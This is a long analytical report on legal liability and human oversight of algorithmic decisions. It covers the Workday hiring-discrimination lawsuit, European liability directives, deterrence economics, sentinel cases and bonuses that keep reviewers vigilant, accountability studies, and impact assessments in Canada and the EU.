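Derek Mobley, who is Black, is over 40 and has disabilities, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers, which saved him from suing each one separately.

He claimed both intentional discrimination and "disparate impact", which means that a practice disproportionately screens out a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it to. A disparate impact claim works well for algorithmic screening because a plaintiff can prove it with statistics about many applicants, without finding out why the software scored one of them badly.

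US discrimination laws apply to employers, employment agencies and their agents, and Workday said it was none of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she ruled that it could be an agent, since its customers had plausibly delegated to it their traditional task of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The federal agency that enforces these laws had filed a brief arguing that Workday could be liable, as Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) notes. Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 she let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over.

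Workday's main public defence is that employers decide. "Our customers maintain full control of their hiring process," a spokesperson says in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’*. The company also says that its tools use only job qualifications and that it tests them for harm to protected groups.

By 2026 three other applicants had joined Mobley, and the plaintiffs had added claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Lin ruled on Workday's attempt to dismiss these and other additions on 22 June. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, go through the decision:

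- The Californian claims survived. The plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in California, and Lin held that the state's law can apply to what a company does there even if the applicant and the job are elsewhere.
- Workday argued that it could be liable as an agent only if its customers were liable. Lin disagreed, because California's Supreme Court had ruled in 2023 that an agent is directly liable for its own part in regulated activities.
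- One plaintiff, Jill Hughes, may argue that the software infers disability from indirect signs such as medical leave.
- Lin dismissed another plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans, and a theory about how Workday hires its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add them.

Bloomberg Law's *Workday Loses Bid to Toss AI Discrimination Suit in California* (2026) likewise reports that the discrimination claims largely survived. Mobley's federal claims were already going ahead. Lin has ruled that the plaintiffs may try to prove that Workday's software discriminates, but has not found that it does.

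Montgomery sees Workday's argument as the inverse of Air Canada's, with both companies placing the decision where they cannot be held responsible for it. The comparison is apt, but Workday has the better argument. Employers can make hiring decisions, and evidence could show that recruiters read applications the software had ranked low. But even if recruiters did read them, the ruling on direct liability means Workday could still be liable in California for the part its software played.

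An employer is responsible for discriminatory hiring whether it built its screening tool or bought it. If it bought the tool, a victim can often sue either the employer or the vendor, and the contract between the two companies determines who bears the cost. Software vendors commonly cap what they owe a customer, sometimes at one year's fees. An employer that loses a large discrimination case may therefore recover little from the vendor whose model caused the discrimination.

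### The new European rules

Europe is making it easier to sue vendors, though mainly over physical harm. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers software and requires no proof of carelessness. People without access to a model would still find it very hard to prove that it was defective, so the directive helps them in two ways.

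A victim who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who sees a document, so secrecy affects how a company discloses evidence more than whether it has to.

Second, the court must presume a defect or a causal link in some cases, unless the manufacturer disproves it. It presumes that a product is defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure,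 the victim only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The directive also covers joint decisions. Suppose a hospital's program misses bleeding on a head scan because of a defect, and a careless radiologist misses it too. The radiologist's carelessness does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the vendor may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. The vendor also cannot exclude its liability to the patient by contract.

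But most victims of the decisions in this report could not use the directive, because it covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. Someone a model wrongly rejects for a job or a loan has usually suffered none of these. A benefits claimant would have to show that the demand made them ill.

The European Commission proposed a second law for such cases in 2022. The AI Liability Directive would have let victims obtain evidence about high-risk systems from institutions as well as vendors, and made it easier to prove that someone's fault had led to a harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal mattered less for joint decisions because the proposal's recitals excluded harm from a human decision that merely took an AI system's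 advice into account, on the grounds that such harm is no harder to trace than any other. Research on automation bias suggests that it is harder to trace.

National negligence and discrimination laws still govern most cases of harmful joint decisions. Under the GDPR, people can also claim compensation, including for distress, from an institution that broke the regulation's rules on automated decisions. They must prove actual damage as well as the breach.

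### The state

A person harmed by a public body can usually ask a court to cancel the decision, but getting damages is harder. In many countries, courts hearing public-law claims decide whether a decision was lawful, so a claimant who wins often gets only a fresh decision. States are also immune from some claims. The US government allows people to sue it for negligence but excludes "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgement. That exclusion could well cover decisions to adopt a model and how many people to employ to check it. American officials sued personally for violating someone's constitutional rights can also claim immunity unless the right was clearly established at the time, and few courts have yet ruled on models. Michigan paid damages over MiDAS only after claimants had taken the state to its highest court twice.

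Some protection is reasonable, because officials who could owe damages for every honest mistake might become too cautious to decide anything, and the money would come out of budgets meant for the public. But the exclusion for policy choices gives more protection to the people who set workloads and error thresholds than to someone who carelessly approves an individual file. If most of the harm comes from the workload, the people who set it should have the weaker protection.

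### How large a penalty has to be

Liability can compensate victims for some of the damage, and it can also prevent damage by making carelessness expensive. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. That is rarely the reviewer, since a manager can give every reviewer eight minutes per file and a vendor can correct a fault for all its customers at once. The manager knows the workload and the vendor knows the model, so it makes sense to let a victim sue either.

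The threat of liability also depends on how likely the institution is to have to pay. Suppose a wrong decision does 100 units of harm. An institution that always pays 100 will take any precaution that prevents the harm for less than 100. If only one victim in ten discovers the error and wins, the expected cost falls to 10, and the institution will reject a precaution that costs 30 even though it would prevent 100 in harm. To restore the full incentive, the institution must pay 1,000 when it is caught. This follows the rule A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell set out in *Punitive Damages* (1998), that damages should equal the harm divided by the probability of having to pay for it.

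| Chance of having to pay | Expected cost if the payment is 100 | Payment needed for an expected cost of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 2 | 50 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 500 | 0.2 | 50,000 |

The last row uses the 0.2% appeal rate alleged against UnitedHealth, which would require damages of 500 times the harm. No court would award that much. The US Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. That limit is just enough for the third row. European courts mostly award only compensation.

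A refund deters even less. Suppose each of the benefits agency's 500 wrong demands was for €1,000, everyone paid, and 50 people then appealed successfully. The agency would return €50,000 and keep €450,000. It would lose money on the errors only if it had to pay each successful appellant more than €9,000 on top of the refund.

Class actions are a more realistic solution than enormous penalties. If one case covers everyone a practice has harmed, the chance of paying for each harm rises towards certainty, and ordinary compensation is enough. If Drozd refuses the request to represent 3 million Cigna members, few of them will sue alone over the price of a routine test.

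Large payments do not deter people who cannot make them. Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem in 1986. A reviewer with savings of 50 has no more to fear from a claim for 1,000 than from one for 50, and a small vendor can go bankrupt instead of paying in full. Requiring vendors to carry insurance would protect victims, but it would improve the models only if insurers charged more for worse ones. The state can always pay, but it uses taxpayers' money, so the payment may have little effect on its officials.

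### Following the model for safety

A common objection to liability is that doctors and officials will follow the model to protect themselves, even when they think it is wrong. Experiments with potential jurors give this some support. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. When the AI recommended the standard dose, participants judged the doctor more favourably for following it. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting it for the standard dose gave the doctor no similar protection. Following the advice therefore sometimes improved participants' judgment of the doctor and did not clearly worsen it.

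*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect. Participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing an abnormality. For a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if an AI had detected it, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too. For lung cancer, the figures were about 79% and 64%. An AI that agreed with the radiologist offered no significant protection compared with using no AI. The radiologist's main legal risk is therefore overruling a warning that later proves correct. This risk would encourage more scans and biopsies.

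Part of that effect is reasonable, since a doctor who dismisses a correct warning has made a worse mistake than one who had no warning. The effect becomes unfair if the system raises so many false alarms that a careful doctor must dismiss most of its warnings. Telling participants the AI's error rates reduced the effect in some versions of the experiment, so courts could reduce the problem by letting juries hear those rates.

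Neither experiment shows what doctors would do. Participants read short descriptions and did not deliberate, whereas jurors in a malpractice trial hear other doctors explain what a competent colleague would have done, and those doctors may take a different view from the participants. *Peer Perceptions of Clinicians Using Generative AI in Medical Decision-Making* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians thought less of a doctor's skill if the doctor relied mainly on AI. The drop was smaller if the doctor used AI only to check a decision. An expert witness might therefore have little sympathy for a doctor who followed a model blindly.

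Liability does seem to change doctors' behaviour, but only moderately. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) used the fact that active-duty American soldiers could not sue over negligent treatment in military hospitals. It found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. The study did not involve AI, and a model might increase the effect of liability by leaving a written record of every warning the doctor ignored.

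Immunity from lawsuits would not remove the pressure to follow a model. American judges already have immunity, yet those facing an election became much more likely to accept an algorithm's recommendation to detain. A better answer to the objection is to make institutions liable for their overall pattern of errors, and reviewers personally liable only for clear carelessness, such as approving files unread. Reviewers with a good reason to override the model would then have less to fear from lawsuits. They might still face pressure from their employer, which could respond to its own liability by telling staff to stay within 1% of the model's projection.

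## Can reviewers be given a reason to stay vigilant?

An institution that has to pay for its errors will want its reviewers to catch them, but it cannot tell from a list of approvals how carefully they read. Any reward for good work, whether money, promotion or freedom from blame, has to depend on something the institution can observe. The most obvious measure, how often a reviewer's decisions turn out to be right, works badly when the model is good, because even a reviewer who approves everything without checking will nearly always be right.

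### The contracting paradox

Checking a file takes the same effort however accurate the model is, but a better model leaves fewer errors to find. The pay needed to keep people checking therefore rises sharply as the model improves, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School called this the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. Managers may respond by delaying the better model, relying on it alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable model that keeps people engaged. Any of these can be rational for the institution, even if a good model and an attentive reviewer would together produce the best decisions.

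*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) looks at the same problem from the worker's side. In its model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI system and how carefully to check the result. As the system's error rate falls, the benefit of checking falls in proportion, but the effort required does not. Workers who are good at spotting errors can become more valuable to their employer, while others, acting rationally in their own interest, delegate too much and check too little. A tiny difference in skill can decide whether someone does a task by hand or delegates it.

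### Paying for correct decisions

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, build on Bastani and Cachon's work with a more general model. The AI system's output is wrong with probability *p*. The reviewer chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, which costs them *c(e)* in time and concentration. If the output is wrong, the reviewer finds and corrects the error with probability *q(e)*. A decision ends up wrong only if the system makes an error and the reviewer misses it, so the share of correct decisions is

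*1 − p(1 − q(e)).*

Suppose the benefits agency pays a reward *R* for every correct decision, and take the simple case in which *q(e) = e* and *c(e) = e²/2*. The reviewer's expected payoff per file is then

*R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2.*

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *Rp* and the reviewer's costs at the rate *e*, so the reviewer's best choice is *e = Rp*. If the agency wants an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the errors, it must set *R* at 0.5/*p*.

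| Model's error rate | Reward per correct decision | Expected pay per file at effort 0.5 | Expected pay per file with no effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 4.75 | 4.50 |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 49.50 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 499.75 | 499.50 |

In every row, the reviewer earns only 0.25 more by making an effort. The rest of the pay is for decisions the model had already got right.

Ordinary spot checks do not solve the problem of keeping reviewers vigilant. The agency might recheck one file in ten at random and pay only for correct decisions among those. That saves on rechecking, but each file has a one-in-ten chance of earning a reward, so the reward has to be ten times as large to give the same incentive. If the model is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who approves every model decision will pass 99% of the checks. Comparing reviewers with each other has the same weakness, since two people who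 approve everything always agree.

Yin and colleagues prove that if pay rises in a straight line with the number of correct decisions, and reviewers care only about their average pay, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*. They also prove that under any other scheme based only on accuracy, expected pay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*. Both bounds grow without limit as *p* falls, but the first grows much faster. When the error rate *p* drops from 10% to 0.1%, 1/*p* becomes a hundred times as large, while its logarithm only triples.

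The proof of the second result assumes one pay rule that has to work at every error rate. An agency that rewrites the rule as its model improves can do better. At an error rate of 1%, it could pay a bonus of about 82 for every batch of 100 files without a mistake. The reviewer's best choice is again an effort of 0.5, and the bonus costs the agency only about 0.5 per file. But someone has to recheck all 100 files, and a reviewer who puts in the effort the agency wants will still lose the bonus about four times in ten. At an error rate of 0.1%, the batch would need to be about 1,000 files.

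Fines would also be cheaper than rewards, but the model rules them out because it assumes pay is never negative. A fine of 50 for each wrong decision gives the same incentive as a reward of 50 for each correct one. At an error rate of 0.1%, the fine would have to be 500, and few people would take a job in which one overlooked letter could cost them that much.

### Sentinel cases

Yin and colleagues propose giving reviewers more errors to find. A sentinel case is a file in which the agency knows the model's output is wrong, inserted to see whether the reviewer notices. If a share *ρ* of files are sentinels and each one caught earns a bonus *b*, a reviewer who cares only about average pay chooses the effort at which

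*ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e).*

The left side is what a little more effort earns, and the right side is what it costs. The model's error rate *p* does not appear on either side. With sentinels in 5% of files and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The reviewer catches half of the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.25 per file, whether the model is wrong in one file in ten or one in a thousand. Effort earned the same 0.25 in the table, but the payments there also covered work the model had done. The agency still has to pay a basic wage and prepare the sentinels.

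Each real error still costs more to catch as the model improves. At an error rate of 10%, reviewers catch one real error in every 20 files, at a cost of 5 in bonuses. At 0.1%, they catch one in every 2,000 files, at a cost of 500. Sentinels make it affordable to keep reviewers attentive, but an institution with a very accurate model must still decide whether reviewing every file is worth the money.

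An agency can also use sentinels to estimate what share of errors reviewers catch, which it can't learn from the rejection rate. If 250 of 5,000 files are sentinels and reviewers catch 125 of them, their catch rate for such errors is probably between 44% and 56%. Scores for individuals are much less reliable. A reviewer who catches half of all errors in the long run could easily catch from 8 to 17 out of 25 sentinels, so an agency that disciplines people for one bad month will often punish reviewers who were only unlucky.

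The scheme needs one addition before a benefits agency could use it. In the model, reviewers never reject a correct output, but real reviewers do. Because the right answer to every sentinel is to reject the flag, a reviewer who rejected every flag unread would collect every bonus, earning 0.5 per file for no effort. The agency could prevent this by also inserting an equal number of flags it knows to be correct and deducting 10 for each one rejected, so that rejecting everything would earn nothing.

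Yin and colleagues tested their scheme on survey and protein data with simulated reviewers, who responded to bonuses as the theory assumes. In another test, the simulated reviewers responded only 25–75% as strongly as the scheme's designer expected, but still made some effort. Neither test shows how real officials would behave.

### False threats in airport luggage

Airports have used something similar with real staff. Bombs and guns are so rare in luggage that a screener might never see one, so many airports use software that adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the images of passengers' bags. The software records how many of these false threats each screener finds and gives them feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who find too few must retrain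 and pass a test before they resume work. Their incentive is therefore to avoid retraining rather than to earn a bonus.

At one European airport, screeners found 88% of the false threats planted to test them. That figure does not show how many threats they would have found without these tests. Laboratory experiments offer better evidence that such tests make people more observant, and suggest that money is only part of the problem. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people detected fewer targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. When targets were rare, people looked at fewer objects in each image and decided sooner that nothing was there. A reviewer who wants to find errors may therefore still miss them if they are rare.

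Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. When the researchers mixed in extra displays that each contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, although they earned nothing for doing so. In a later version with eye tracking, the detection rate rose from 68% to 76%. The students seem to have improved because the extra displays made targets feel more common, since a further experiment suggested that feedback alone did not explain the improvement.

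The improvement was limited to targets that the researchers had planted. When students searched for both Ts and Os but the extra displays contained only one of these letters, they became better at finding only that letter. They looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had been seeing more often. This suggests that an agency's choice of sentinels will affect which errors its reviewers look for, although searching for letters is much simpler than judging a benefits claim.

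Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make sentinels. The first is to reuse past errors that people have corrected. These errors are realistic because the model made them, but they exclude the kinds of error that nobody has ever noticed, and reviewers may get no better at finding those. An agency can reduce this problem by rechecking a random sample of approved files and turning the errors it finds into new sentinels. The second way is to alter a correct output, which can produce any kind of error, but the result may look artificial.

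Airport screeners recognise some of the false threats as fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and estimate that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software projected the weapon onto loose items in a tray, but 8% when it projected the weapon onto a bag or suitcase.

Recognising sentinels weakens reviewers' incentive to check files but does not necessarily remove it. In Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer's effort depends on how likely they think it is that an ordinary-looking file is a test. If reviewers put this chance at 4% instead of 5%, effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If they can pick out every sentinel before doing any work, they have no reason to check anything else. Yin and colleagues argue that people can usually recognise a sentinel only by checking the output,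 which is what the agency wants them to do. This argument is less convincing for old benefits claims, whose dates could immediately reveal that they are tests.

### Paying for independent judgement

An institution can also pay reviewers to work out the answer for themselves. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, start by showing why a rational person might follow a model they could beat. Such a person accepts the model's advice whenever

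*chance the model is right ≥ own chance of being right − cost of effort ÷ (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong).*

Suppose a reviewer gains 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, and the effort of judging independently is equivalent to losing 0.2. That effort is worthwhile only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model by over 10 percentage points. A reviewer who would be right 88% of the time will therefore follow a model that is right only 80% of the time. A bonus of about 0.23 for each correct independent answer would offset the effort and remove the bias toward following the model.

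Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to classify 30 distorted photographs with help from an AI system. Participants could see how confident the system was in each answer. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p for every correct answer, plus another 3p if they had solved the photograph themselves. A third also earned 3p, plus another 6p if they had solved the photograph themselves when the system's confidence was low. Participants in every group could earn at most £1.80 each.

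The targeted bonus reduced overreliance and improved results. The flat bonus led people to put the extra payment ahead of accuracy. It rewarded them for working alone even when the system was more likely to be right. Both bonuses required a correct answer, which could match the system's, so neither rewarded disagreement for its own sake, as a quota of disagreements would.

Like checking only borderline cases, a targeted bonus gives reviewers no reason to question a model that is confidently wrong. That matters less if the model's weaknesses are predictable. Predictability also makes oversight cheaper, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. The researchers also knew the correct answer for every photograph, whereas a benefits agency knows it only for sentinels and rechecked files.

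### Having to answer for a decision

People may also take more care if they expect to have to justify themselves. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, tested whether this reduces automation bias. In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors. Wilkins cites this experiment in a thesis as evidence that accountability improves performance.

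In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put professional pilots through simulated flights in which the automated systems sometimes failed. Telling pilots they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. If so, an institution cannot get the same result by telling its reviewers they are accountable.

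Tennis offers evidence from real decisions that a forum could overturn in public. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a call and have the Hawk-Eye camera system rule on whether the ball was in or out. Here a machine checks a person, the reverse of the arrangement at the benefits agency, but the officials still knew that their mistakes might be exposed. Hawk-Eye had recorded where balls landed at some tournaments before players could challenge calls, so *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) could compare officials' initial calls in 109 matches where players could not challenge and 589 where they could.

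The possibility of being corrected by a machine did not make officials careless. For balls landing within 100 mm of a line, their error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with challenges, though not significantly so. But their mistakes shifted toward calling balls in. For balls landing less than 20 mm from a line, officials wrongly called 8.6 percentage points more of the out balls in and 4.1 points fewer of the in balls out.

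Almog and colleagues think officials were avoiding the more awkward reversal. If Hawk-Eye overturns an "in" call, the point is normally settled. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players can dispute that decision. Officials also adjusted during matches, and more strongly after a wrong "out" call. However, tournaments did not adopt the system at random. When the researchers compared only events observed both with and without challenges, the shift was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

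Evidence from baseball suggests that a single correction has only a brief effect. In 2026, Major League Baseball began letting players challenge ball and strike calls, and the automated system overturned 54% of the challenged calls. *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that umpires changed how they called similar pitches after a reversal, but that the change did not consistently last into the next game. The paper also cites work by psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock showing that accountability can reduce or amplify bias, depending on the conditions.

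At the benefits agency, someone who receives a wrong demand may appeal, but nobody appeals when a reviewer wrongly drops a valid one. If only appeals can expose reviewers' mistakes, reviewers may start dropping doubtful cases, as the tennis officials started calling doubtful balls in. The agency may want this leniency, but it should decide how much it wants instead of letting that depend on which mistakes come to light.

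### Planting errors safely

A sentinel that a reviewer misses must not affect anyone. If reviewers catch half of 250 sentinels, they will approve 125 demands that the agency knows to be wrong. If the model has a 1% error rate, the same reviewers would approve only about 24 wrong demands in the other 4,750 files. If the software failed to hold back the missed sentinels, the test would therefore do about five times as much harm as the model.

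The safest sentinels are closed cases with the names changed, because there is no live claim to disrupt. In airport screening, the test gun is only an image on the screen. Altering the output in a live case is riskier, especially in a hospital, where a false report could delay treatment even if the software corrected it minutes later. Sentinels also take time from real cases, about 17 hours for 250 of them at four minutes each.

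An institution that profits from errors has no reason to test its reviewers honestly. In Medicare's WISeR pilot, a reviewer who catches wrongful refusals reduces the contractor's income. The contractor might plant only requests that its software had wrongly approved, and none that it had wrongly refused. Its reviewers would become good at finding the mistakes that cost the company money, and it could truthfully report a high detection rate. Airports don't profit from missing bombs, yet regulators in many countries still require them to run such tests. If an insurer or benefits agency gains from its mistakes, someone else would have to choose the planted cases and decide what detection rate is too low.

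## Can the public approve a system beforehand and outsiders inspect it afterwards?

Outsiders can check a model and its reviewers before an institution adopts the model, when it is still easy to reject, but they have only plans and test results to examine. They can also check after adoption and examine real decisions, though by then the model may have harmed people.

### Green's two stages

Green found little evidence that human review works as the laws assume, so he proposes that government agencies justify both a model and its human review before they may use either. The agency would first write a report explaining why the model should play any part in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, whether to use a model would depend on how much individual discretion the decision needs and how well the model has performed in open tests on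 that task.

Green would rely mostly on the model when a decision needs little discretion and the model is trustworthy, and would have people decide alone when a decision needs a lot of discretion and the model is unreliable. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the model only if research shows that it improves their decisions. The benefits agency is probably a mixed case, because whether somebody was overpaid is largely a matter of rules, but one flag in five is wrong.

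The report must also show that people can oversee the model. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap experiments on members of the public, then running experiments with the officials who will do the work. The benefits agency could give its reviewers 500 closed cases, 100 of them with wrong flags. At four minutes each, the cases would take about 33 hours to review. If reviewers caught 50 of the 100 wrong flags, their true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%. Because vigilance can fade, Spatola recommends testing people again after repeated exposure. Green also proposes that agencies keep monitoring overrides after they adopt a model.

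In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had such a procedure for surveillance technology since 2018. A city department publishes a report on what it wants to use and how, and the City Council discusses it in an open meeting, then approves or rejects it. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests notice and comment, the usual American procedure for making regulations. The agency publishes a proposal, anyone may comment, and the agency must justify its final version in light of the comments. This is weaker than a council vote because the agency still decides.

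Green wants the process to make leaders answer for their choices. When Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. If he had needed to defend the system in public beforehand, blaming the investigators would have been harder.

Public review might also have stopped Robodebt. If officials had published an honest description of averaging, anyone with irregular earnings could have pointed out the flaw. Approval offers less protection when the public wants a harsh system, because claimants are a minority and a majority can approve a system that mistreats them. In 2013, Dutch politicians demanded tougher action against benefit fraud, and the tax authority's campaign had broad support.

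### Impact assessments in Canada and the EU

Governments have more often chosen impact assessments, in which an institution examines a system's purpose, risks and safeguards before using it. Canada has required them since 2019 for federal systems that make or support administrative decisions. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, expressed as a percentage, puts the system in one of four levels.

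That deduction can move a system to a lower level. A system with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. With 62 points for safeguards, its risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, which is Level II. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a person to make the final decision at Level III but not at Level II. The guide to the questionnaire also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the right one, so on questions about risk, an unknown answer adds as few points as possible.

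Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a "fundamental rights impact assessment" from public bodies, private providers of public services, and institutions that use high-risk systems for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must then notify a regulator, but do not have to wait for its permission. The duty was postponed to December 2027 with the other high-risk rules. The Act lists Article 26, but not Article 27, among the breaches that can bring a €15 million fine, so member states will set the penalty for skipping an assessment.

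| | Green's proposal | Canada's directive (2023 version) | AI Act, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the institution show that reviewers catch errors? | Yes, by experiment | No | No, it only describes the oversight |
| Who outside the institution sees the assessment? | The public | The public, and at least one expert reviews the system from Level II up | A regulator; public bodies also register a summary |
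| Who can refuse beforehand? | An elected body, where there is a vote | The department's own head at Level III, a committee of ministers at Level IV | Nobody |

Canada's directive makes a senior official responsible for completing the impact assessment, which Thompson would like. It also reserves the government's right to test vendors' software and to let outsiders audit it. Colorado, by contrast, repealed its requirement for impact assessments before it took effect.

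### Have assessments stopped anything?

Many Canadian systems have no published assessment. The Conversation's *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians* counted only 18 in 2024, five years after the directive. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined the 409 systems in the federal AI register, launched in November 2025, and found few completed assessments. They cite a study that found public assessments for about 12 (4%) of 303 automated tools. The 4% figure makes the gap look larger than it is, because some tools, such as translation programs or office chatbots, may not need an assessment. But the register has almost no information about how border officers use one tool that flags high-risk travellers and draws on 28 banks of personal data.

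Departments also influence what counts as a system. Since 2018, Canadian immigration officers have used a program called Chinook to summarize visa files. The immigration department describes it as a tool based on Microsoft Excel that makes no decisions, and Das and colleagues could not find it in the register under that name.

Even a published assessment may leave out what the people affected care about. The immigration department did assess a separate system that sorts visitor visa applications by risk, and published an expert's review of it. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit. The assessment emphasised transparency and safeguards, while applicants pieced together the reasons for decisions from one another's experiences. Long waits disrupted applicants' lives, and the assessment did not adequately cover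 this harm. People who post on Reddit are not typical applicants, but the department could have learned about the harm by asking some applicants.

It is hard to know how often assessments have stopped a system. Canadian departments publish the final version of an assessment shortly before the system goes into use, so a project that officials abandon after a bad assessment may leave no public trace. Some projects may also have improved during the process. *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* (2021), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, reported that most assessments were internal exercises that had not substantially involved the affected communities.

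Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. The city consulted a council of benefit recipients and their advocates, who objected, and it adjusted the model when tests showed bias against migrants. In a 2023 pilot with real applications, bias appeared in a different direction, and the city dropped the project (*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2025). The city stopped because the model failed a test, and a questionnaire about whether a department has a process for testing bias cannot reveal such a failure.

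### Policy made in software

Approval at the start does not cover later software updates, some of which change policy. Talbert's *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (2026) gives the example of eCAT, a program that US Social Security Administration examiners must use when they first decide a disability claim. It takes examiners through the five steps of the legal test in a fixed order, with set questions and required fields. It then generates a standard explanation of the decision, which becomes an important part of the record that judges see if the claimant appeals.

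The law may allow an examiner to reason about a case in several ways. If eCAT makes one of them impractical, that line of reasoning will be missing from the explanation, and a judge cannot tell whether the examiner considered and rejected it or could not practically use it because of the software. The claimant cannot challenge the omission either. This problem goes further than automation bias, because even an examiner who distrusts the software must use it to record their reasons.

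Talbert has only weak evidence that such design affects outcomes in eCAT itself. The agency once altered the program to stop examiners from "inadvertently" basing decisions on a particular rule. Talbert says this changed how the legal standard worked without amending the regulation, but it may only have prevented a common mistake. His stronger example is the immigration tool. It stopped recommending release, a change nobody had to announce as a new rule, and officers then released half as many people.

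American agencies must normally invite public comment before adopting a rule that binds people, but not before changing their internal procedures. Talbert would treat software as a rule if officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or similar interests, it limits the lines of reasoning that the law allows, and its structure shapes the official record. Agencies would have to disclose the relevant design and consider inviting comments on major changes. Minor adjustments would be exempt. This boundary is sensible, but the agency would initially decide which changes are minor, and months of required consultation could delay fixing a harmful fault.

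### Who can inspect?

Several kinds of outsider can examine a system once it is running, but they differ greatly in what they can see and what they can do about it.

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Expertise | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State audit office | Legal right to public bodies' records, less often to vendors' | High, reports to a parliament | Strong on management, growing on models | Publishes and recommends |
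| Inspector general | Broad, from inside the agency | Depends on who can dismiss them | Knows the agency well | Recommends, refers crimes to prosecutors |
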